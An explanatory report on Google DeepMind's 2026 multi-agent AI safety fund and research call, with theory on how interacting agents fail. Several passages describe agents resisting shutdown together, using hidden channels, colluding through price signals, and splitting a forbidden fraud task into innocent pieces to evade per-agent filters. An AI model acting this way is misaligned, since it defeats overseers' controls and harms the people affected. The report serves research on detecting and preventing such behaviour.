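# Google DeepMind's June 2026 work on the risks of millions of interacting AI agents

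## What Google DeepMind announced in June 2026

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence research laboratory. On 11 June 2026, it and four partner organisations opened a fund of up to $10 million for outside researchers to study what happens when millions of AI agents, built and run by different parties, interact online. A week later, the laboratory published two documents on keeping AI agents secure, one of which treats groups of agents as a separate security problem. The fund and that document both address the concern that a group of AI systems can cause harm even if each one behaves well when tested alone.

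Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the post that opened the call, offers money for research that nobody has done yet and reports no experiments or findings. It states that new collective behaviour can appear suddenly in large groups of agents, and that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure or monitor such changes. It poses its two examples of possible trouble, an unpredictable burst of economic activity and new security problems, as questions. The post is good evidence of what the laboratory worries about, but other evidence is needed to judge whether the worry is justified.

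### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a similar definition from Google's security engineers, who describe agents as systems that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act on their own towards goals the user has set. A system that finds a washing machine, haggles over the price and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends one is not.

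An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a shopper asks an agent to find a washing machine for under $500, delivered by Friday, the shopper is that agent's principal. The agent contacts four shops, each with a sales agent whose principal is the shop. One sales agent offers free delivery instead of a discount, and another cuts its price after a competitor does. These five agents form a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents whose actions affect one another. They also form a multi-principal system, because they act for different principals and no one party governs them all, so the shopper can switch off her own agent but cannot read the other agents' instructions.

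A single shop that runs three agents, one to watch the stock, one to set prices and one to write to customers, also has a multi-agent system, but the owner can read every log, rewrite every instruction and stop the whole thing at will. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), most multi-agent systems today are of this kind, and the mixed systems the fund is about, which have many owners, are only beginning to appear.

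Google is helping to pay for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, and it also has a commercial interest in their arrival. *Google Moves AI Agents into the Mainstream* (Waters, 2026) reports that the company presented agents as a product strategy at its I/O developer conference in May 2026, with uses across Search, personal assistants, office software, developer tools and smart glasses. *Google Preparing For AI Agents To Leave The Building*, from the advertising trade publication MediaPost, describes the company's preparations for agents that work across several businesses instead of inside one. In advertising, that would mean agents from different companies running a campaign together, with no person logging in to adjust the bids.

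### The partners and the order of events

Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, is a philanthropic organisation founded by Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a UK charity that supports research into how advanced AI systems can cooperate for everyone's benefit. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency that funds ambitious and uncertain research. Google.org is Google's charitable arm. Two of the five organisations named in the announcement, Google DeepMind and Google.org, belong to Google. The announcement gives only the total funding, not each funder's share.

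The funding will go to outside organisations. Under the rules in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), universities and non-profit research bodies anywhere in the world may lead a project, but companies may take part only as junior partners. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

On the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review published an interview with two of the people behind the fund, Rohin Shah and James Fox. The article, Will Douglas Heaven's *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (2026), is the fullest public account of their reasons. Shah directs Google DeepMind's research on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. (Alignment is the degree to which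 an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend.) Fox leads the Science of Trustworthy AI programme at Schmidt Sciences.

The Russian technology news site 3DNews covered the story on 12 June. Its article is a secondary report, so the interview and the funders' own pages are more authoritative.

Google DeepMind published the two security documents on 18 June and introduced both in *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026). The first, the *AI Control Roadmap*, is a plan for the agents that Google runs inside its own business. It treats them as potential insider threats, a security term for those who could do harm using legitimate access. The second, *Three Layers of Agent Security*, is a framework for policymakers, and its middle layer is multi-agent systems. Shah worked on both the fund and the security documents, which raises the question of how much the concern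 behind the fund shaped the security work.

### Why pay outsiders, and why now

Shah told Heaven that the main reason for the fund was that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet". Taken literally, this is too strong. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), the full text of the call, traces its ideas through some forty years of earlier work, back to a 1986 work by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Google DeepMind acknowledges in its own post that basic frameworks for multi-agent safety exist. According to the call, researchers lack a common set of realistic environments in which to run present-day agents against one another and compare results. This claim is narrower than Shah's and easier to believe, since a subject can have decades of theory without an agreed way to test it.

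His second reason was that academics can look far ahead and take up questions that aren't a priority for anyone in a company laboratory. Heaven pointed out that $10 million is small compared with the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams, so the sum makes more sense as seed money for a field than as the laboratory's main effort on the problem. Google DeepMind also argues that safety standards need the backing of a diverse body of independent researchers to be transparent and work for everyone. Refael Angel, co-founder of the security firm Akeyless, made a similar point to MIT Technology Review, saying that no single laboratory should write the standards because everyone else has to trust them.

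In June, Shah thought that "a few more months" remained, in Heaven's paraphrase, before agents would be numerous enough across the economy for the risks to become a real concern, and he wanted to get ahead of that moment. The fund seems unlikely to do that. The funders planned to choose recipients in autumn 2026, and the projects run for one to two years, so most of the finished work should arrive in late 2027 or 2028. If Shah's estimate was right, agents will be widespread well before then. His urgency also conflicts with his argument that the strength of academic research is its patience, since patient work is poorly suited to a deadline a few months away. The fund looks more useful as preparation for the years after agents become common.

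The near-term dangers Shah and Fox described were fairly ordinary: scams, cyberattacks, and prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. Shah looked at what people already do to one another online and asked what the agent version would be. Fox described the internet as a digital commons that society depends on, and wanted to keep it from sliding into anarchy. When Heaven asked about something larger, such as widespread economic collapse, Shah said that it certainly wouldn't happen by the end of the year. Heaven pointed out that the end of the year was only six months away, and Shah laughed and moved the date to "a while after that".

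Angel had reservations about the work as a whole, warning that safety researchers can neglect dull problems that already exist in favour of exotic ones that may never arrive. One existing problem is that a single sentence in a document can hijack an agent, even when no other agents are involved. Fox replied that risks which looked hypothetical a few years ago are now real. That is a fair reason to fund speculative work, but it doesn't show which of today's hypothetical risks will become real next.

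### What a test of one model can miss

Most safety evaluations examine one model by itself. Testers give it tasks, watch what it does, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. Google DeepMind argues that this leaves out emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody can readily predict from each member alone. The associated danger is population-level risk, which comes from interactions among many agents and may not show up in a test of any one of them.

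In an invented example of this mechanism, two shops sell the same washing machine and each has a pricing agent. The first shop has a good reputation for service and tells its agent to charge 5 per cent more than the competitor. The second wants to be slightly cheaper and tells its agent to charge 1 per cent less. Both instructions are sensible. Tested separately against a competitor with a fixed price of $100, the first agent will follow its instruction by charging $105 and the second by charging $99, and neither will change its price again.

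When the agents respond to each other, each full round multiplies the second shop's price by 1.05 and then by 0.99, or 1.0395 overall, a rise of almost 4 per cent. The price doubles after eighteen rounds, which takes eighteen minutes if the agents reprice once a minute. Neither agent has disobeyed anyone. The fault comes from how the two agents interact, so it would not appear in a test of one agent alone.

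The example also shows why better alignment of each agent would not be enough. Both pricing agents did just what their principals wanted. A shopper wants a low price and a shop wants a high one, so agents that serve them perfectly still have conflicting goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation also concludes that work on the safety and alignment of individual models is insufficient for multi-principal systems. It expects market forces to deal with some of the resulting problems but not others. A market would probably fix the runaway price, since both shops would lose customers and investigate. But if the two agents had settled on a steady price somewhat above the competitive one, both shops would have gained at the shopper's expense and had no reason to investigate.

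A company can test its own agent before release, but the agent will join a population made up largely of other people's agents, which the company does not control and may never have seen. The number of possible interactions makes testing harder still, since a million agents can form about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Fox and Shah both held that studying single agents, or even small groups, cannot show what a very large number of them will do. Fox added that one cannot assume agents built on large language models will always act rationally. Much of the economic theory of bargaining and markets assumes rational players, so its predictions may fail if the agents do not act rationally.

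The example of the two pricing agents shows that testing an agent in isolation can miss a fault, but anyone who had seen both instructions could have predicted that fault by multiplying two numbers. Shah and Fox need the stronger claim that real agents, whose behaviour no one has written down as a rule, will combine in ways that even a careful observer of each agent could not predict. Shah drew an analogy with human institutions, which "can accomplish things that no individual human can". The analogy supports the idea that a group may be more capable than its members, but it doesn't show how large the group must be or whether what it accomplishes will be harmful.

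The idea also has support beyond the funders. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay published in the magazine Noema that November, Bariach and Law (2026) argued that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough, and that safety will depend on the world the agents share. This agreement adds no evidence, and Shah and Fox did not claim to have much. They told MIT Technology Review that the only way to find out is to run realistic simulations, in which researchers put large numbers of agents into a sandbox, a contained environment they can observe and reset, and study what the agents do.

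## What the funding call asks researchers to find out

In the call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences and its partners ask how to ensure safety when millions of agents, built and deployed by many different parties, interact. They divide this question into four research areas: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight and control. Testbeds come first because researchers in the other areas need somewhere to run their experiments. Applicants may work across several areas, but the funders prefer depth to breadth.

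Three earlier documents inspired the agenda. "Distributional AGI Safety", from Google DeepMind, and "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe how groups of agents could become dangerous. ARIA's "Scaling Trust" thesis is about a possible remedy, a secure way for agents to make contracts with each other without an intermediary.

### Testbeds

A testbed is the kind of sandbox that Shah and Fox called for. Researchers have already put language models into simple games and simulated social settings, but the funders consider these too unrealistic. They want populations of frontier models, the most capable available, that interact over long periods and have realistic tools, memories, budgets and means of communication. It is still an open question how to build such an environment so that its results also hold outside it.

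The funders set five requirements:

- Scalability: the testbed can hold a realistic number of agents, with a realistic variety of tools and knowledge.
- Fidelity: the agents in it behave as frontier agents do, not as simplified stand-ins.
- External validity: researchers can state the real-world conditions under which its results should and should not be trusted.
- Safety and security: researchers can provoke dangerous group behaviour without letting it loose.
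- Reproducibility: different teams can compare their methods on equal terms.

Some of these requirements conflict. An agent with a live internet connection is realistic but poorly contained. Once a company retires the model used in an experiment, nobody can reproduce that experiment exactly. External validity depends on data about what deployed agents do, and much of that data belongs to the companies that run them.

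Scale and fidelity conflict mostly because of cost. Suppose each decision by a frontier agent costs one cent. A simulated market of 1,000 agents, each making 100 decisions, would then cost $1,000 to run. One run with a million agents would cost $1 million, the largest grant on offer. Researchers need many runs, since a crash in a single simulation could be due to chance.

The funders suggest using distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate large ones. If a distilled model costs a hundredth as much, the million-agent run costs $10,000. The savings are only useful if the small model imitates the large one accurately in the decisions that affect the result. A small model that makes the same choice as the large one 99 per cent of the time would still differ in about a million of the run's 100 million decisions. Those differences may be harmless, or they may include the rare,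 strange actions that start a cascade, which is a failure that grows as it spreads from agent to agent.

A useful project would build a virtual marketplace and run it twice at each of several affordable sizes, say 100, 1,000 and 5,000 agents, once with frontier models and once with distilled ones. If prices became unstable under the same conditions in both versions, researchers would have some reason to trust results from distilled models in a market of a million agents. They still couldn't be sure, because a new kind of behaviour might appear only above 5,000 agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation is already supporting a similar but smaller effort. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one of the new fellows will build a testbed for groups of agents that do research and development. It will include "honeypot" agents, decoys that give other agents a chance to collude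 so that researchers can see whether they do.

### The science of agent networks

Researchers with a testbed could try to predict how a group of agents will behave from the traits of each agent, such as how well it plans, how readily it cooperates and how easily others can manipulate it. They could also use features of the group, such as its size, the mix of agents in it and who can talk to whom.

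The funders are particularly interested in "phase transitions", a term from physics for abrupt changes such as the freezing of water. A simple model of spreading errors shows how one could arise among agents. If each agent that receives a false price passes it on to 0.9 others on average, the error reaches about ten agents in total and dies out. If each agent passes it on to 1.1 others, the error grows, and at the fiftieth step it reaches about 117 new agents on average. A small increase in how much agents trust one another's messages can therefore make an error spread widely instead of dying out. In a real network, nobody knows in advance how many others each agent will pass an error to, and that number may change as agents learn or as owners update them.

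The funders also want a workable definition of a "collective agent", a group that behaves as though it had goals of its own. Several definitions exist, but Schmidt Sciences considers them hard to apply because some rest on abstractions that researchers can't easily match to a real system, and others need an infeasible number of observations and experiments. Testing every possible subgroup of just 20 agents, for example, would take about a million experiments.

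Other projects in this area would look for dangerous abilities that a group has and its members lack. In the call's four examples, agents might coordinate to resist shutdown, develop hidden channels of communication, accumulate resources together, or split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. A safety filter on one agent may block a request to plan a fraud, for example. But if the task is split so that one agent collects the names of a company's suppliers, another drafts a polite invoice and a third looks up who approves payments, each piece looks like ordinary office work.

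Researchers could study this by giving a set of forbidden tasks, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts, to single agents and to groups of different sizes. They would record how often each succeeded and whether the filters on individual agents detected the attempts. Single agents would need the same total computing time as the groups, because they might then succeed just as often. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of extra computing time for an emergent ability.

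### Agent infrastructure

Agent infrastructure is the set of shared protocols by which agents identify themselves, communicate, build reputations and make binding commitments. One example is A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents. The funders think such protocols are designed more for usefulness than for security. They also think a protocol becomes very hard to replace once many people depend on it, so they would rather pay researchers to attack and strengthen existing protocols than to design competing ones.

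Identity is difficult for AI agents because most human arrangements for trust assume that a person has one body and one continuous life, and neither assumption holds for agents. A passport works because its holder can't be copied, and a bad reputation hurts because the person who earned it can't easily escape it.

Suppose a sales agent has earned an excellent rating over 10,000 honest sales, and its owner makes a thousand copies. If every copy inherits the rating, a thousand sellers have a rating that only one agent earned. But if copies never inherit ratings, an honest shop that adds a second agent for the holidays has to start that agent with no rating. The owner can also change the model underneath the agent or add one sentence to its instructions, and the old rating then describes an agent that no longer exists. If the agent cheats its customers and its rating collapses, the owner can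 delete it and open a new one with a clean record.

Attaching an agent's reputation to its owner helps, since owners are harder to copy than software. But an owner may register under several names, and some people will have good reasons not to want every purchase tied to their identity. A dishonest owner can also create hundreds of agents that praise one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. The funders therefore reject proposals that carry over human reputation systems or blockchain-based identity systems without dealing with these differences.

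The same properties also make some new solutions possible. An agent's code can sometimes be read before an agreement is made, which isn't possible with a person's mind. The call cites a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz for this idea. In a simple version, two parties each hand their decision to a small program that both can read. Each program cooperates only if the other is identical to itself. Neither party can then gain by secretly switching to a program that cheats, because the programs would no longer match and the cooperation would end. This is much easier with a ten-line program than with a large language model, whose behaviour nobody can work out from its code. That is presumably why the funders suggest delegating the commitment to a simpler sub-agent that others can check.

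Cryptography is another partial answer. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The shopper's agent from the earlier example could prove that it is authorized to pay $450 for a washing machine without revealing its $500 limit, which the seller would exploit.

A good test project would set up a marketplace with a rating system and pay a team to abuse it by copying, altering and deleting agents. Researchers could compare ratings attached to the agent's name, to its owner and to the exact version of its software, and count how many fraudulent sales succeeded with each method.

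ARIA already funds work in this area through its Scaling Trust programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as nearly £50 million, several times the size of the joint fund. One part of the programme pays for open-source tools. Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh leads a project on security reasoning for new multi-agent protocols, and Samuele Marro at the Institute for Decentralized AI leads one on designing such protocols automatically. Peter Gilbert of the RDI Foundation leads a project to develop and measure agents' ability to take apart, audit and verify cryptographic protocols. The programme also covers robots. Amanda Prorok's team at the University of Cambridge is working on watermarks hidden in robots' movements, which could help certify which control policy a robot is running.

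Two further teams work on theory, including whether designers can build confidentiality into an AI system itself and whether a model can learn to produce a proof alongside its answer that others can check. ARIA plans to pit the programme's tools and agents against one another, under deliberate attack, in a competition called the Arena, and it awards new grants every quarter. ARIA is building a new set of tools, while the joint fund concentrates on the protocols that people already use. The two efforts complement each other reasonably well, though ARIA's tools will have to compete with entrenched rivals, a problem the joint call describes.

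### Oversight and control

The last area concerns agents already in use, because even good infrastructure will not prevent every failure. The aim is to detect harmful group behaviour, trace it to its source and stop it. This is hard because no one can see all of the agents' activity. Each owner has only its own agents' logs, and a marketplace operator sees only what happens on its own site.

Collusion can be harder to detect when investigators have only partial records. It is coordination between agents that harms others, whether the agents agreed on it or fell into it without communicating. Two sales agents might use the last digits of their prices as signals, so that a price ending in 97 cents would mean "I will not go lower". Every message would look normal to a human reader. An investigator with full access to both agents might find the pattern, but one who sees only the public prices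 would have to distinguish it from coincidence. The funders ask for methods that work with partial records and, ideally, protect the privacy of the people whose agents the investigator is watching.

Failures that involve several agents are also hard to trace. A shopper's agent may hire a price-comparison agent, which buys data from a third agent, which copied a wrong figure from a fourth. If the shopper overpays, the four owners each hold one piece of the explanation, and some would prefer not to share it. The funders also invite work on extending control protocols from single agents to groups. These protocols are safeguards designed to hold even if an AI system tries to get around them.

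The call mentions circuit breakers and limits on how often agents may act as ways to stop a failure in progress. On stock exchanges, a circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too quickly. Both measures could be applied to the two pricing agents described earlier, whose prices climbed almost 4 per cent per round. A breaker that halted sales once the price had risen 20 per cent would trip in the fifth round, and a person could then check the instructions and find the mistake. A limit of one price change per day would not correct the mistake, but the price would take eighteen days to double instead of eighteen minutes, giving the shops plenty of time to notice.

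A related measure is to desynchronise agents, so that they act at different times. If a million agents all check their owners' bank balances at midnight and move the money to whichever account pays the most interest, they may overwhelm a bank that could have handled the same transfers spread over a day.

These measures have drawbacks. A breaker interrupts honest trade if its threshold is too low and trips too late if it is too high. Agents that expect a halt may rush to trade before it comes and so trigger it. Neither measure would catch two agents that hold a steady price slightly above the competitive one, because nothing moves abruptly. A breaker's reach also depends on who installs it. A marketplace can halt trading on its own site, but the agents may carry on elsewhere.

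Researchers could measure these trade-offs by running the same simulated market under many thresholds and speed limits, and recording the losses prevented and the honest sales blocked. Economists have relevant tools in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result, and information design, the study of what to reveal to whom. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a project under a separate programme in which Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying both tools to the control of advanced AI. They are also studying whether an AI system's designer can shape its behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which is not possible with people.

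### What the fund will not pay for

The funders give three general reasons for excluding topics: other programmes already cover them, they concern individual agents, or they fall outside the call's technical focus on whole systems. Schmidt Sciences does not always say which reason applies to a topic, but the reason is usually clear.

The call excludes research on the safety of single agents because that research has other sources of money and would not solve the problem of interaction. The exclusion covers defences against prompt injection, even though Shah and Fox named prompt injection among the dangers they had in mind. The call does cover research on how attacks spread, such as how a hijacked agent passes an attack to others, but not methods that stop a malicious web page from hijacking one agent. This distinction is defensible, but it means the fund won't help much with the mundane,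 existing problem that Refael Angel warned about.

The call excludes toy systems, such as repeated games in which players choose from a short list of moves, because their results may not carry over to real agents. A language-model agent can write anything, use tools and remember past dealings, so it has options that such a game leaves out. A team may still use a simple game if it has a credible method for extending the results to realistic agents. This exception is important because simple games are cheaper to run, easier to repeat and easier to understand than a million-agent simulation.

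Solutions that need one party to govern every agent are out because multi-principal systems have no such party.

The funders also exclude conceptual, philosophical and policy work that has no technical element or plausible path to technical use. Schmidt Sciences' rules forbid lobbying, attempts to influence legislation, and research meant to advocate a particular policy. This keeps a small fund focused, but the fund won't pay for studies of purely legal or political questions. Even if a researcher shows that a circuit breaker works, for example, someone will still have to decide which authority can order one across several countries and hundreds of companies.

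The call excludes unequal access to agents because the funders regard it as a separate agenda, though they acknowledge it is related to multi-agent safety. This is the least convincing of the exclusions. If one seller can afford 10,000 excellent agents and each shopper has one mediocre agent, that imbalance is a property of the population and could well affect who manipulates whom. Researchers may still include agents of different abilities in their experiments, but they can't use the money for technical measures aimed at the inequality itself.

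The call also has several smaller exclusions for work that proposals might loosely call "safety". It excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable, including work that makes them better at cooperating in general, because agents that cooperate well could also collude well. It excludes training that makes an agent more cooperative if researchers test the agent only alone or in pairs. It also excludes tools that help humans negotiate with one another, which belong to a different field, and product development, which companies can pay for themselves.

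### How many projects, and which ones

Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work and pilot studies, or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger or collaborative projects. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each, or thirty-three at $300,000 each.

Earlier programmes suggest a similar figure. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, reports that Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for a $10 million programme on AI safety, an average of about $370,000 each. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund has made slightly larger grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million. Between 20 and 30 projects seems a sensible guess for the new fund, or five to seven for each research area. The number could be lower, since $10 million is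 an upper limit.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a public list of recipients. In late October, the blog of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which announced the call in June, had no post about awards. The programme may not be late. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* promises only to notify applicants in autumn, which has a few weeks left, and the funders may have told the winners privately. But outsiders cannot yet tell which parts of the agenda will receive money. If most of it goes to testbeds, for example, the fund could produce few findings by 2028, even if the testbeds are good.

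### Is the fund too small and too late?

The fund drew criticism on the day it opened. *Google DeepMind tiene miedo de sus propios agentes* ("Google DeepMind is afraid of its own agents"), a 2026 post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, called $10 million a budget line compared with Google's yearly spending on AI infrastructure. Like Heaven's comparison with the laboratory's research budgets, this is not quite fair, since a grant programme for universities doesn't have to cost as much as building data centres.

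The fund also looks modest beside other grants, which are a better yardstick. Johnson (2026), in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*, reports that Google.org gave $36 million in October 2026 to 17 organisations that use AI for climate and health research. That is more than three times the multi-agent fund, and an average of about $2.1 million per recipient. The British government's Alignment Project has £27 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. According to UK AISI, it received more than 800 applications for its first round and funded 60, which suggests that safety research has plenty of willing researchers but too little money to fund them.

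Grant size also matters scientifically, because the call asks about millions of agents, and at one cent per decision a single large simulation could use up a whole grant. By comparison, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's own experiment with 100 agents. Companies could narrow the gap cheaply by giving researchers free use of their models. Adams notes that one project in Schmidt Sciences' earlier programme received computing support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. The new fund's published rules allow researchers to spend their grants on cloud computing but don't guarantee similar support.

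The complaint about timing is harder to answer, since Google had promoted agents at its developer conference only weeks before it helped open the fund. TIC's en la Web compares this sequence to selling self-driving cars and then announcing a competition to study the accidents. The blog recommends freezing any agent that can make purchases or transfers until its owner has auditable logs and regularly tests it against attacks. Later in June, Montti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* that a senior scientist at the company had said any system will naturally fail at scale. The headline overstates this remark, since an engineer could say the same of telephone networks. Still, an engineer who expects failures would normally want to study them before the product reaches everyone.

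The funders' defence is that markets will leave gaps. As a condition of the grants, reviewers consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely. The argument is sound for much of the agenda. A company has good reason to stop its agent from losing its customers' money, but less reason to prevent a cascade that mostly harms people who aren't its customers. A public testbed would help a company's competitors as much as the company itself, so each company would prefer that someone else pay for it.

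This explains why somebody should pay for the research from outside the market, but not why the sum should be $10 million or whether Google should have waited before promoting agents. If anything, a company that believes markets neglect these dangers has more reason to be careful about its own products. The critics are right about the order of events, but their complaint is about how Google releases products, and cancelling the fund would make that problem worse. TIC's en la Web concedes that independent research would move even more slowly without the money.

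### Company money and independence

The same blog sees a conflict of interest when a manufacturer pays to study the risks of its own product. Besides Google's own two organisations, Schmidt Sciences has close links to the company through Eric Schmidt, who, as Adams notes, was Google's chief executive for a decade and its executive chairman for another four years. Only ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation have no obvious tie to Google.

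Some of the terms protect researchers. Companies may not lead projects, and researchers normally keep the rights to whatever they invent. Schmidt Sciences usually pays through gifts, which tend to carry fewer conditions than contracts.

Other terms leave the funders room to influence the research. According to Schmidt Sciences, the funders consider the applications jointly, and whichever of them pays for a project may add its own limits or guidance to the award. Schmidt Sciences pays for longer projects one year at a time, and each further payment depends partly on progress. None of this is sinister, and yearly reviews are a normal way to avoid wasting money. But a team that finds a serious flaw in a funder's product halfway through its project might reasonably worry about its second-year funding. The published rules don't guarantee that researchers may publish results a funder dislikes,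 and they don't name the reviewers.

There is no evidence that any funder has interfered, but no awards have been made public, so there has been little opportunity to look for it. A more realistic concern is that funders will influence which questions get studied, rather than put pressure on results. The call favours strengthening existing protocols, one of which came from Google, over replacing them. It leaves out most policy research and the subject of unequal access to agents, both of which could lead to uncomfortable conclusions for a large company. Each choice has a reasonable explanation, and ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation endorsed the same agenda. But a researcher who thinks companies should deploy fewer agents, or deploy them later, will find little in the call to apply for.

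Companies can fund research without controlling it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it, but a government institute runs the programme, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals, according to UK AISI. The new fund could come close to that standard with little effort if the funders stated, when the awards appear, who paid for each project, who reviewed it and what conditions came with the money.

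## Theories of how a group of agents can be dangerous when its members are not

Researchers wrote most of the theory behind the fund in 2025, when groups of advanced agents were still rare. They had little direct evidence, so they reasoned from economics, older automated systems and small experiments. This let them describe how harmless agents might form a harmful group, but not estimate how often that will happen.

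### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The broadest survey is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with 44 authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It names three ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It distinguishes them by what the agents want and by whether anyone else wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. In an invented example, two self-driving cars from different manufacturers meet on a narrow road, and both need to get past without a collision. One manufacturer has trained its cars to pull over to their right, and the other to their left. Each rule works between cars of the same make, but when the two makes meet head-on, one car's right is the other's left, so both steer towards the same side of the road. Neither car is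 defective, and a manufacturer that tested only its own cars would never find the problem. The report includes a case study of coordination failures in driving.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Suppose 100 fans each send an agent to buy concert tickets from a site that can handle 2,000 requests a second. If every agent sends ten requests a second, the site works. An agent that sends 50 has a better chance of getting good seats, so each agent has a reason to send 50. If they all do, the site receives 5,000 requests a second and crashes, and nobody gets a ticket. Economists call this a social dilemma. As with the two pricing agents, better alignment wouldn't help. The report's more serious examples of conflict include military uses and extortion.

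Collusion differs from both because it is cooperation that people don't want. It can undermine safety measures as well as markets. A company might have one agent write software and a second agent review it. If both benefit when jobs finish quickly, the reviewer may pass work that it should reject. The company would then lose its safeguard, though its records would still show a completed review for every job.

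### Seven sources of trouble

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure. They don't present the list as complete, and some of the factors overlap. The examples in this table are invented and mostly come from the washing-machine market described earlier.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information mislead or misjudge one another | A sales agent knows that a machine has a weak pump, and the shopper's agent doesn't |
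| Network effects | A small change in some agents, or in their links, alters the behaviour of the whole group | A popular price-comparison agent switches to a new data source, and thousands of agents change their bids |
| Selection pressures | Training methods or customers' choices favour bad behaviour | Shops keep whichever sales agent sells most, including one that exaggerates |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two pricing agents push each other's prices up |
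| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would suit both | One agent won't pay before delivery, and the other won't ship before payment |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a whole with new abilities or goals | Several agents each learn one fact about a customer, and together they know enough to impersonate him |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new targets and methods | An attacker hijacks a trusted supplier's agent and uses it to send instructions to 50 shops |

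Selection pressure is easy to overlook because a population can get worse without any agent in it changing. Bariach and Law give the example of 100 fishing boats whose captains hear a radio warning that whales are nearby. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with all the fish. If the boats were agents, their owners would soon notice which ones made money and replace the others. Training each agent to be more considerate would not stop this, because owners would discard the considerate agents. A rule that fined the boats that carried on more than their catch was worth would reverse the outcome.

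### How a small change in each agent can alter the fate of a network

Hammond and colleagues list phase transitions among the destabilising dynamics. The false price in the previous section was an example. It died out at 0.9 new errors per agent and spread at 1.1, with a threshold of 1 calculated from averages alone. A fuller model can relate the threshold to each agent's reliability and account for chance. The numbers in the following illustration do not describe any real network.

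Suppose each faulty agent sends work to 10 others, and each recipient picks up the fault with probability p. Each faulty agent then causes an average of R = 10p new faulty agents. If p = 0.08, R is 0.8, so the first faulty agent leads to an average of 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. Counting the first agent, the average outbreak is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

At p = 0.12, R is 1.2 and the same sum has no limit, but many outbreaks still die out early by chance. The chance that all ten recipients escape the fault is 0.88^10, or about 28 per cent. Let q be the chance that an outbreak eventually dies out. Each of the ten jobs must then either fail to pass on the fault, with probability 0.88, or pass it to an agent whose own outbreak dies out, with probability 0.12q. So q = (0.88 + 0.12q)^10, and the solution below 1 is about 0.66. About one outbreak in three therefore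 grows without limit in the model.

Between these two cases, each agent's chance of resisting the fault falls only from 92 to 88 per cent. A tester who tried the fault on one agent 100 times would expect 8 failures in one case and 12 in the other. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three, so the tester could easily mistake one case for the other. A thousand trials would separate them clearly, but the tester would also have to know how many others each agent sends work to, which no test of one agent can reveal. A network's designers could also reduce that number to limit outbreaks without improving any agent. If each agent sent work to 5 others instead of 10, R would fall to 0.6 even at p = 0.12, and the average outbreak would be 2.5 agents.

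Real networks break several of the model's assumptions:

- The model never runs out of healthy agents. If a million agents linked up at random, an outbreak at R = 1.2 that took off would stop after reaching about 310,000 of them.
- Every agent in the model has ten contacts. Suppose instead that nine agents in ten handle one job each and the tenth handles 91, which keeps the average at ten. If the busy agents receive as much work as they send, most faults land on a busy agent. At p = 0.08, each new faulty agent then infects 6.6 others on average instead of 0.8.
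- Each agent in the model resists or fails independently. Agents that run the same underlying model may all fail together, a problem that Hammond and colleagues list as correlated failure. In the extreme case, 8 per cent of faults would fool every agent they reached and the other 92 per cent would fool none, so an R below 1 would offer no protection against the dangerous few.
- The probability p never changes. In practice, owners repair their agents, which lowers it. An agent that hears the same false claim from several others may be readier to believe it, which raises it.

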